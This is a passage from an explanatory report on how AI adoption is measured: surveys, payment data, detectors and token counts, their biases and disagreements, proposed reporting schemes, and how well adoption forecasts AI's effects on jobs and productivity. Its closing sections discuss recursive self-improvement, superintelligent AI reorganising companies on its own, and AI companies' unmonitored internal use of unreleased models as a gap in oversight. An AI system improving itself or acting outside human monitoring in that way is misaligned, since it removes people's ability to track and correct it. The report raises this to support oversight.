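| Surveys of workers and executives | Workers low, executives probably high | Two to three months | Academics, central banks, polling firms | Exaggerate use to impress, or hide it |
| Ramp's payment data | High for US businesses | About a month | Ramp | Move free users onto a $1 plan |
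| Government contracts and inventories | Low for everyday use, high for planned systems | Months | Government agencies | Relabel ordinary software as AI, or split one use into several entries |
| Government chatbot logs and trials | High in trials, unclear in released logs | Months to years | Public bodies | Withhold chats, or switch to personal accounts |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's records | Towards heavy users and each company's own market | One to five months | The two companies | Publish only flattering statistics |
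| Microsoft's country estimates | Low for the US and China, possibly high where computers are rare | About three months | Microsoft | Make Windows open Copilot unprompted |
| Word frequencies | Uncertain, probably high for whole papers | Months | Researchers, using public archives | Avoid the marker words |
| AI detectors on official documents | Low, because most use leaves no published text | About three months | Researchers and detector companies | Reword the text |

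Private companies control the data or the tool in four of the nine rows. Goldschlag warns that a company can stop publishing statistics whenever doing so no longer benefits it.

### Disagreements that definitions explain

Some signals appear to conflict only because they measure different things. The gap between the United States and India is far larger in Claude's records than in Microsoft's estimates, but Claude's records count conversations and Microsoft's estimates count people, so both can be right.

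Estimates of AI writing on the web also conflict less than they seem to. Pew found signs of AI on 10% of pages, while Graphite, a search-marketing firm, estimated that 49.9% of new English-language articles in early 2026 were mostly AI-generated. Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports* attributes most of the gap to the samples. Pew included forums, homepages and category pages, while Graphite included only pages its software identified as articles or lists.

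Weighting and a longer list of technologies explain about 39 of the 60 percentage points between the Census figure (18%) and the executives' figure (78%) in American surveys from late 2025. Allen recommends using each survey for its own question. The Census gives the share of businesses that use AI, the Real-Time Population Survey gives the share of workers who do, and the executive survey gives an upper bound on how many people have access to AI at work. This is sensible, but about 21 points remain unexplained, so the Census rate could still be far below the true share of businesses.

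### Disagreements that remain

There is a similar gap between the New York Fed's regional surveys and the Census. More than 60% of service firms and about half of manufacturers in the region used AI in August 2026, according to Human Progress' *Regional Businesses Are Adopting AI Without Widespread Layoffs*, which quotes the bank. The Census rate was about 25%. Firm size can't explain the difference, because the Census rate was only 41% even among firms with 250 or more employees. The New York Fed also found that AI use tends to be concentrated among a small share of each firm's workers, so Census respondents may overlook it.

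A survey by the consultancy McKinsey found that nearly nine in ten respondents' organisations used AI regularly in mid-2026. Benaich points out that 36% of those respondents worked at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. Organisation size probably explains much of this gap, but again not all of it.

Surveys of workers also produce different estimates. Goldschlag cites a Pew figure of 21% for 2025, about half the Real-Time Population Survey's figure for that November. Weighting firms differently can't reconcile the two figures, because both surveys count workers.

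The measures agree better on growth. A change of ten percentage points means different things at 20% and at 50%, so a fairer comparison uses the odds, the number of adopters for each non-adopter:

odds = adoption rate ÷ (1 − adoption rate)

On the simplest S-shaped curve, the odds rise by the same factor every year.

| Measure | Earlier rate | Later rate | Growth in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census, US firms | 17.3% (November 2025) | 24.6% (October 2026) | 1.6 times |
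| Ramp's customers | 44.8% (October 2025) | 56.8% (October 2026) | 1.6 times |
| US workers, generative AI | 35.2% (second quarter of 2025) | 45.2% (second quarter of 2026) | 1.5 times |
| Microsoft, US residents | 26.3% (first half of 2025) | 33.0% (second quarter of 2026) | 1.4 times |
| New York Fed, service firms | 40% (2025) | Over 60% (2026) | Over 2.2 times |
| New York Fed, manufacturers | 26% (2025) | About 50% (2026) | About 2.8 times |

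The measures in the first three rows start from very different levels but grow at nearly the same pace, as one would expect if they track the same spread of AI with different thresholds for counting someone as a user. The New York Fed's figures for firms are an exception, and so is the survey by Hartley and colleagues, which found that use at work had recently fallen.

### Agreement between measures that share an error

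Pew found signs of AI on 35% of the web pages dated after ChatGPT's release. Researchers at Imperial College London, the Internet Archive and Stanford found the same share among websites newly published by mid-2025. But Search Engine Journal notes that both studies used some version of the Pangram detector, as did Graphite, which also used two other detectors. Pew also counted pages while the other group counted websites, and the dates differed, so the two figures could have differed even if both were right.

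Suppose each study has an error from the detector, with standard deviation *s*, that is the same in every study, and an error from its own sample, with standard deviation *e*, that is unrelated to the others. The average of *n* studies then has a standard error of

√(*s*² + *e*²/*n*)

If *s* and *e* are both 5 percentage points, a single study has a standard error of 7.1 points. Averaging four studies that use the same detector lowers it to 5.6, and averaging a hundred would still leave it above 5. If the four studies used different detectors with unrelated errors, the standard error of their average would be 3.5.

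Studies that use the same detector can agree because they share its errors. If Pangram missed a quarter of the AI text in court filings, government documents and analysts' reports, as it did with some scientific passages in Epoch AI's test, studies of all three would report 15% when the true share was 20%. Trends are more reliable because an error that stays the same every year mostly cancels out. But if text from new models becomes harder to detect, AI writing would seem to level off in several professions at once.

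A second measure is more useful if it doesn't share the first one's sources of error. The rise in federal lawsuits by people without lawyers therefore supports the detector results for court filings better than another Pangram study would. Surveys can share a source of error too. Gallup and the Real-Time Population Survey both put AI use at work close to 50%, but neither counts AI that workers don't recognise, so their agreement doesn't show how common such use is.

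### Open-weight models that companies run themselves

The best recent evidence on open-weight models in American companies comes from an investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China. The committees concluded that US businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but that much of this use is hard to track. A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

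Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises what the committees learned about three companies:

- **Airbnb** runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on US providers' computers. One assistant handles about 80,000 interactions with guests and hosts a day, and another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
- **DoorDash** had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that had cost at least $5,000 to run.
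- **Anysphere** built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. This became public only after an independent developer recognised it.

Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid a Chinese developer, so searching for such payments would have found nothing. But the committees cited a DoorDash founder's social media post about using a Moonshot model, according to Quartz (2026). Airbnb's chief executive had also told Bloomberg that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen, according to Memorandum.

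The three companies can't be used to estimate an adoption rate, because the committees chose them as illustrations and the committees' chairmen are arguing for restrictions on Chinese models. The figures on use are still fairly credible, since they come largely from the companies' own answers.

Several signals could register this kind of use, each of them partially:

- **Downloads.** Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the leading site for open models over a year, according to the House report. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, counts more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. But a student's experiment and the model behind 80,000 conversations a day can each begin with one download.
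- **Payments.** Ramp can see payments to platforms that host open-weight models, but a bill for rented computing power often doesn't show which model a company ran.
- **Surveys.** An informed respondent at Airbnb would answer "yes" to the Census question, so the adoption rate loses little when large companies run their own models. The amount of use and the choice of model are what go missing. DoorDash could list its model families and what they cost, so some companies evidently keep records that a survey could ask about.

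Even a company that wants to answer may not know which AI models it uses. Cursor's customers had no easy way to tell that they were using a Chinese model. Townsend (2026) reports in *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* that Cisco found a model's country-of-origin label can hide the earlier models it depends on.

### Other uses that several measures miss

**AI inside purchased software** is missing from surveys because people don't notice it, and from payment and contract data because it has no separate price. When a pharmacy texts a customer that a prescription is ready, an AI model may have been involved without the customer or even the pharmacist knowing. The national accounts have no line for AI, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Research Spotlight*. An AI company's API records include this use if the software calls its model, but under the software company's name, so a hospital's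 use would look like use by the technology industry.

Classified work is exempt from AI inventories and usually from public records requests. Military computers on closed networks presumably don't send browsing data to Microsoft. Contracts are the main signal that does cover this work, but they show purchases rather than use.

AI agents may test software, reconcile accounts or search through files without publishing anything. AI detectors then have no text to score, and a survey counts a worker with one agent the same as a worker with fifty. Token counts are the best measure of this work, and economists are starting to use them. Michigan Public's *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* (2026) describes a study based on 380 trillion tokens. It also describes a free-for-all among tech workers, known as "tokenmaxxing", after which companies such as Uber and Amazon reined in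 token use. Token counts can therefore rise or fall a lot without a similar change in useful work.

**AI companies' own use of unreleased models** barely shows up in these measures. A company whose staff ran thousands of agents on such a model would add at most one "yes" to the Census survey. It would pay no outside supplier, and the published usage studies cover only products that customers can use. Outside evaluators can sometimes see more. According to Bot Mutiny, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. That evidence concerns the pace of progress more than the amount of use, but it shows how much outsiders depend on the company's permission. The gap barely affects national adoption rates, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know how much AI contributes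 to building new models.

### Proposals for combining sources

The simplest approach is to put the measures side by side, as the Stanford Digital Economy Lab does in its Adoption Monitor. In November 2026, the Monitor showed that 62% of Americans used generative AI at work or at home as of May. Nearly 90% of users used it every week, but only about a quarter used it every day. Because the Monitor doesn't average its sources, readers can see when one survey moves against the others. But it consists almost entirely of surveys, so it can't show AI use that all surveys miss.

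*Counting AI* (Brookings, January 2026), by Christos Makridis and Erik Brynjolfsson, proposes a Generative AI Intensity Index that combines official surveys with AI companies' own metering. It builds on *The U.S. Needs A Generative AI Intensity Index* (New, Meyjes and Carson, 2025). AI companies already count tokens or queries to bill customers. Under the proposal, they would convert all use, including images, into a common unit, Normalized Token Equivalents, and report totals by industry and region without naming customers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, would write the technical rules. Surveys would supply what the metering lacks, such as the share of firms that use no AI.

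The conversion into a common unit would be hard to keep stable. If a design firm uses 1 million tokens of text and generates 100 images, its total is 1.1 million when each image counts as 1,000 tokens and 2 million when each counts as 10,000. A new model that does the same job with half the tokens would lower the index. The index would also miss open-weight models that companies run themselves, because no provider meters them.

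Sorting customers by industry is also difficult. Goldschlag explains that official industry codes apply to individual business locations, while an AI company may know only which firm pays the bill. He thinks AI companies are unlikely to have the information to assign these codes. He recommends that they share customer data with statistical agencies, which could match it to confidential business records as they already do with patents.

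Such a match could also test the Census survey. Suppose the Bureau found 1,000 respondents that had definitely used a paid AI product in the past two weeks, and only 600 had answered "yes". If the survey missed the same share of all AI users, its October 2026 rate of 24.6% would imply a true rate of 41%. The match counts here are invented, but real ones would do more to explain the remaining 21-point gap than another independent survey. The estimate would still be approximate, since firms that use only free tools may be more likely to answer "no".

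Better official surveys of workers would be easier to arrange. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* proposes adding three short questions to the Current Population Survey, which covers about 60,000 households a month. If 50,000 workers answered, the margin of error for a change between two rounds would be roughly 0.6 percentage points, compared with 2.4 in the Real-Time Population Survey. The Current Population Survey also includes government employees and the self-employed, whom the Census Bureau's business survey leaves out.

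Privacy limits all of these plans, because detailed totals can identify a company. The Census Bureau already withholds about 28% of the business survey's state-level figures for this reason, according to Goldschlag. An index by industry and region would have the same problem wherever one large customer accounted for most of the use.

### Whether to require companies to report usage

Makridis and Brynjolfsson want to build their index in partnership with AI companies, and Goldschlag recommends data-sharing agreements. A legal duty to publish usage figures would go further. It would cover companies that prefer not to take part, prevent companies from choosing which results to release, and require them to keep publishing when it was inconvenient. A common standard would also make companies' figures comparable.

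The House report's disclosure proposals include a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials" that would list the AI components in a product, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). These could reveal open-weight models and AI inside purchased software, two of the largest blind spots in the indirect measures. But like a federal inventory, a list of components wouldn't show how much anyone uses them.

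Congress requires the federal inventories, yet auditors still find large gaps in them, so a legal duty to report does not guarantee complete data. If private companies had to report too, they would have commercial secrets to protect, and small ones might struggle with the paperwork. A definition written into law could also be out of date within a year or two.

Penalties for using Chinese models would make the data worse. The House report also proposes barring these models from federal contract work, so a contractor that disclosed using one could lose business. Some contractors would stop using the models and others would keep using them without saying so, and both responses would lower the reported figures.

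A narrow reporting duty looks more workable than a broad one. The largest AI providers could report active accounts and tokens to a statistical agency, by type of customer and country, under the confidentiality rules that already protect Census answers. They already hold these numbers, so reporting them would take little extra work. They could also report their own staff's use of unreleased models in the same way, which no other proposal here would capture. For models that companies run themselves, a confidential survey question is probably better than a duty on every business with a server, because regulators would have few ways to check what those businesses reported.

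## How well the signals forecast AI's effects on society

Forecasting how many organisations will use AI is much easier than forecasting what AI will do to jobs, pay and output. American businesses have recently predicted their own AI use six months ahead with an error of only one or two percentage points. But no measure of use has clearly predicted changes in employment or productivity across the whole economy. Employment of young workers has fallen behind in occupations where AI could do much of the work, although economists still debate how much of the gap AI caused.

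### How well firms predict their own AI use

The Census Bureau also asks businesses whether they think they will be using AI during the next six months, which gives a forecast that can be checked six months later. TechInformed reported that these forecasts had become more accurate by late 2025, citing a working paper from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the agency that compiles the US national accounts. The paper, Highfill and Samuels' *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, describes a learning curve in which adoption was at first slower than firms expected, then briefly faster, and more recently close to expectations. The BEA's *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* reports that firms' forecasts were on average within two percentage points of actual use, though accuracy varied greatly between industries.

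An error of two percentage points is small when 20% of firms use AI but large when 4% do. A fairer test is whether firms' forecasts were more accurate than assuming the rate would stay the same.

| Forecast made | Rate at the time | Firms' forecast | Actual rate six to seven months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2023 | 3.7% | Over 4.6% | About 4.2% |
| February 2024 | 5.4% | About 6.6% | About 5.7% |
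| Fourth quarter of 2025 | About 17.5% | Over 20% | Just over 21% |

The first row is based on TechInformed's report that firms expected the rate to grow by more than a quarter, but that it grew by 14%. The forecast in the second row comes from *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time*, a Census Bureau working paper, and the outcome comes from Allen's growth figures.

In 2023, firms' forecasts were barely more accurate than assuming no change. In early 2024 they were less accurate, because firms expected the rate to rise by 1.2 points and it rose by about 0.3. By late 2025 their forecast was clearly better, since assuming no change would have given a rate more than three points too low.

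Businesses may now be underestimating growth in their AI use again. In Census Bureau surveys from December 2025 to early May 2026, 20 to 23% of businesses expected to use AI within six months. By the survey that ended on 1 November, six months after the last of those forecasts, 25.0% were using it. The Bureau had reworded the question by then, but the rate had already reached 24.6% under the old wording. In late 2025, businesses in finance and in professional services also underestimated how much their use would grow by the following spring.

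An accurate national forecast can also include many wrong individual ones. If 220 of 1,000 firms expect to use AI, but 60 of them don't and 60 other firms do, the forecast total is correct even though 120 firms were wrong. The Bureau could measure these errors by comparing each firm's forecast with its answer 24 weeks later.

Forecasts for several years ahead look much less reliable. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that in the executive survey of summer 2026, a net 4% of firms expected to start using AI within three years. But in the United Kingdom, the share of firms using AI had risen by ten points in less than one year.

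### The Apollo chart

On 7 September 2025 Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, described a fall in AI use at large American firms as the start of a slowdown. His chart showed a moving average of six Census surveys for each size of firm. Among firms with more than 250 employees, the average share using AI had dropped from about 14% to 12% over the summer.

Two writers in Fortune took the chart as a sign of trouble. Lichtenberg (2025), in *‘Human skills’ are at a premium again*, wrote that many corporations appeared to be reassessing what AI was worth to them. Kahn (2025), in *Is the AI bubble about to burst?*, called the fall worrying for investors but said it might be a blip, because the share of firms that expected to use AI in six months had not dipped.

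Chance could explain most or all of the fall. In the surveys from late 2025 that Allen examined, large firms gave only about 440 of 20,000 answers (2.2%). With 440 firms, a rate near 13% has a margin of error of around three points in a single survey. Averaging six surveys reduces the noise, but a change between two such averages two months apart still has a margin of about 1.5 points, and weighting widens it. Kahn read the fall from the chart as 1.5 points and Lichtenberg as two. Slok's readers also measured from the peak of a noisy series, and such a series usually falls after its peak.

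The old Census question asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, so even a real fall in the reported rate would not have covered most uses of AI. Lichtenberg's article made the figures harder to interpret because it gave 9.2% as the rate for large firms in the second quarter of 2025, when that appears to be the rate for all businesses.

There may have been a real pause. Allen found that adoption slowed around the second quarter of 2025 in most of the large industries he compared. Finance was an exception, and its adoption rate more than doubled over the year to September. But the survey of workers recorded its strongest growth in AI use at work between August and November 2025, just after Slok published the chart.

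The Bureau replaced its question about AI use in production in autumn 2025, so nobody can tell whether large firms' use recovered. Their use of AI in any business function rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in early October, according to Willison's updated chart. Forecasting a retreat from AI based on the summer of 2025 would have been a mistake.

### An S-curve through two surveys

To forecast adoption several years ahead, a researcher has to assume something about the shape of its growth. The simplest S-shaped curve is the logistic:

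*a*(*t*) = *K* ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *a*(*t*) is the adoption rate at time *t*, *K* is the ceiling where growth stops, *r* sets the speed of growth and *t*₀ is the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling. On this curve, the ratio of firms that have adopted AI to firms that eventually will but haven't yet, *a* ÷ (*K* − *a*), grows by the same factor every year.

In Kent Applied's tabulation of Census data, AI use in any business function rose from 17.3% in the survey that ended on 16 November 2025 to 24.6% in the one that ended on 4 October 2026.

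With a ceiling of 100%, the ratio of adopters to non-adopters rises from 17.3 ÷ 82.7 = 0.209 to 24.6 ÷ 75.4 = 0.326, equivalent to a factor of about 1.66 a year. After two more years at that pace, the ratio would be 0.894 and the adoption rate would be 0.894 ÷ 1.894, or 47%.

With a ceiling of 40%, the ratio of the adoption rate to its distance from the ceiling rises from 17.3 ÷ 22.7 = 0.762 to 24.6 ÷ 15.4 = 1.597, equivalent to a factor of about 2.31 a year. At that pace, the ratio reaches 8.55 after two more years, and the adoption rate is 40% × 8.55 ÷ 9.55, or 36%.

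| Date | Ceiling of 40% | Ceiling of 100% |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 (measured) | 24.6% | 24.6% |
| October 2027 | 31% | 35% |
| October 2028 | 36% | 47% |
| October 2031 | 40% | 80% |

Both curves pass through the two measured points. Between those points they differ by at most 0.3 percentage points, less than the sampling error of a single survey, so the data can't show which ceiling is right. The actual rate was 19.5% in early May 2026, about 1.5 percentage points below both curves, and it then rose faster than either.

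Small changes in the inputs also change the forecast a lot. If the first rate were 0.5 percentage points too low and the second 0.5 points too high, the 2028 forecast with a 100% ceiling would be 43% instead of 47%. Errors in the opposite directions would make it 51%. Starting from the survey that ended on 8 February 2026, when the rate was 17.5%, gives 55%.

The ceiling depends partly on how many businesses will ever have a use for AI, and partly on what share of AI users the survey identifies. If the Census question identified only 60% of the firms that use AI, the measured rate would level off at 60% even when every firm used it. A ceiling of 40% already looks too low for large firms, whose average rate has passed 40% and is still rising, but they are less than 1% of all firms.

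### Whether AI use predicts jobs, pay and output

To test whether AI use predicts AI's effects, economists rank occupations or industries by how much people in them use AI, or by exposure, which usually means how much of the work AI could do. They then check whether employment, pay or output has changed differently in the higher-ranked ones.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the most prominent study of this kind, used payroll records up to June 2026 from ADP, which processes wages for millions of US workers. It found no evidence of widespread job displacement. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations was 19% lower than it would have been had it kept pace with that of young workers in less exposed occupations. More experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

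The 19% measures how far employment in the exposed group has fallen behind employment in less exposed occupations, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. If employment in less exposed occupations had grown by 10%, the exposed group would have shrunk by about 11% (1.10 × 0.81 = 0.89). If employment in less exposed occupations had grown by 30%, the exposed group would have grown by about 5%.

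A gap like this can also be too small to notice in national statistics. Suppose young workers in exposed occupations would otherwise make up 2% of all workers. A 19% shortfall in their number would reduce total employment by about 0.4%, even if none of the people affected found work elsewhere.

In the first version of the study, from August 2025, the employment gap was 13%, while pay had hardly diverged. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors also used the Anthropic Economic Index and found that employment had declined mainly in occupations where people used Claude to automate tasks, and much less where they used it to assist with them. The employment gap has widened steadily since then. This is moderately good evidence that exposure can predict where young people's employment will weaken, because a pattern that appeared only by chance in the 2025 data would probably have faded.

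The gap's persistence doesn't show that AI caused it, because other causes can last too. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies ended a long hiring boom around the time ChatGPT appeared. Both would have hurt young programmers even without AI. The first version of the study adjusted for shocks to individual firms, which accounts for a company cutting hiring in every occupation but not for a fall in demand for junior programmers at most companies at once.

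Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, introduced a measure called observed exposure. It combines the tasks that language models could do in theory with the tasks that people actually use Claude for, and gives more weight to automated uses. They compared workers in the most exposed quarter with workers who had no measured exposure, and found no systematic difference in how unemployment had changed since ChatGPT's release.

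For workers aged 22 to 25, the study found tentative signs of slower hiring into exposed occupations. Young people started such jobs at a rate about 14% lower than in 2022, but the result was only just statistically significant. According to TechInformed, Anthropic corrected the chart of this result three days after publication because it had swapped the labels of the exposed and unexposed groups.

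The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A graduate who can't get a first job as a programmer may stay at university, work in a shop or stop looking. In each case, employment of young programmers falls without raising the count of unemployed programmers. Unemployment by occupation is therefore a poor test of whether firms have stopped hiring beginners.

Massenkoff and McCrory also compared observed exposure with the government's employment projections for each occupation up to 2034. Where exposure was ten percentage points higher, projected growth was 0.6 points lower. This is weak support for the measure because it compares one forecast with another rather than with actual employment.

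A more serious objection is that Claude attracts far more programmers than other chatbots. Any measure built from its logs will rank programming near the top, so a slump in programming jobs unrelated to AI could make observed exposure look like a good predictor. Usage data from several AI companies would allow a better test.

Studies have found some links between AI use and output, but the timing makes them hard to interpret. *AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, by Makridis, Highfill and Samuels, compares the same industry across different states. Where more workers reported using AI in 2025 and early 2026, real output had grown faster since 2020. Employment had too, but that estimate was imprecise. Much of the growth came before the measured AI use, and a business that is doing well has more money to try new tools. The result therefore describes where people use AI, as the researchers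 make clear, and is not a successful forecast.

The same study found no such pattern when it used the Census Bureau's adoption rates by industry. With only one rate for each industry, a state where most banks use AI looks the same as one where few do, so the Census figures may be accurate but too coarse for this purpose.

Another BEA paper, *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (2026), tested whether industries with more AI had faster productivity growth. Its main estimate was positive, but the link weakened under other assumptions about timing. The paper also notes that about 13 years passed between Robert Solow's remark that computers were missing from the productivity statistics and a consensus among economists about computers' effect on productivity. One would expect a weak link in 2026 whether AI had no effect on productivity or a large effect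 that was slow to appear.

Highfill and Samuels looked over a longer interval, comparing firms' reasons for adopting AI between 2016 and 2018 with later changes in each industry. Industries where firms more often wanted to expand their range of goods or services later had relatively faster productivity growth. Where firms wanted to automate tasks done by workers, labour's contribution to output growth did not fall significantly. The data were too coarse to isolate AI's effect, and the AI firms used in 2016 was very unlike today's language models, so the results are a poor basis for forecasting how agents will affect employment.

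Tabarrok notes that in last winter's Census supplement, at least 92% of businesses in every sector except information reported that AI had not changed their employment. Information also has the highest adoption rate, so reported effects seem to appear first where AI use is most common. But firms that reported a change were split about evenly between increases and decreases. An adoption rate could therefore help to predict where employment will change, but not whether it will rise or fall.

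Better adoption data would not settle most of the disagreement among forecasters. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collected forecasts from experts and the general public and examined why the experts differed. They differed mainly because they held different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would progress. Two experts could therefore accept the same adoption figures and the same forecast of AI capabilities and still expect very different numbers of jobs.

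The experts in that study strongly favoured targeted measures such as retraining, while the public also supported a job guarantee and a universal basic income. Governments may not have to wait for the forecasts to agree. Tawil (2026) argues in *The AI Labor Debate* that the case for starting to act doesn't depend on knowing whether AI will hollow out jobs, reshape them gradually or create new ones.

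### How much adoption data matter for forecasts

Adoption data is most useful to researchers who expect AI to affect society only as fast as institutions change. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of change in society will depend more on how fast people and organisations can change. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. They want to know whether those trials could become faster too.

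This position grew out of *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. Electricity is a useful comparison for forecasters because the number of factories with a connection was a poor indicator of how many had rebuilt their production around electric motors.

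Even if Kapoor and his co-authors are right, the share of firms using AI is only a rough guide to AI's effects. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes widespread adoption as "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a broader economic impact. The Census Bureau's AI supplement comes closer to measuring organisational change, with questions about training, changes to workflows and new investment, but the Bureau has run it only twice.

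Other researchers expect the largest effects to come from AI that does AI research. If a company's models help it build better models, which then help build even better ones, progress could become extremely fast. This is called recursive self-improvement. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that their essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and that superintelligent AI could bring far greater changes than a normal technology would.

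Adoption rates would give almost no warning that AI was speeding up research at AI companies. Suppose five of these companies, with 10,000 employees each, went from using no AI to using it all day. That would add 50,000 AI users among about 160 million American workers, raising the share who use AI by 0.03 percentage points, or about one person in a survey of 3,500. These companies already use AI heavily, so the rate would stay the same while their research sped up.

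McCrory doesn't expect AI to destroy jobs as soon, or on as large a scale, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, does. But he concedes, according to Fortune (2026), that if AI began to automate innovation itself, standard economic models would allow for explosive change.

Kapoor and his co-authors also test for recursive self-improvement. In their first results, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers that leading AI agents had produced. AI has improved rapidly on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and the researchers see a growing gap between its performance on those tasks and on open-ended research. These results are evidence that the agents tested could not yet replace AI researchers, but weaker evidence about how much AI speeds up a team that includes people. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before suggests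 that the speed-up could already be large.

The deeper disagreement is about what would happen after a company built a far more capable AI. Kapoor and his co-authors expect hospitals, courts and regulators to keep limiting its effects, and criticise the idea that superintelligence would simply overcome these obstacles. Proponents of that idea can reply that a sufficiently capable AI might do much of the reorganising itself, for example by running new companies that compete with slow ones. Existing adoption data can't show which view is right, because they all come from a period when people had to put AI to work.

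Adoption data can forecast some of AI's effects better than others. AI can't change how insurers handle claims until insurers use it, so surveys and payment records should give some warning of that change. But a cyberattack might require only one group with access to a powerful model, and one group's use wouldn't noticeably change the national adoption rate.

The two camps agree more about what governments should be able to see. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025) sets out positions shared with people who expect the rapid self-improvement described in the forecast *AI 2027*. Both camps supported wider use of AI in the economy, but also independent audits, more government capacity to track AI, and measures to prevent recursive self-improvement that no outsider is monitoring.
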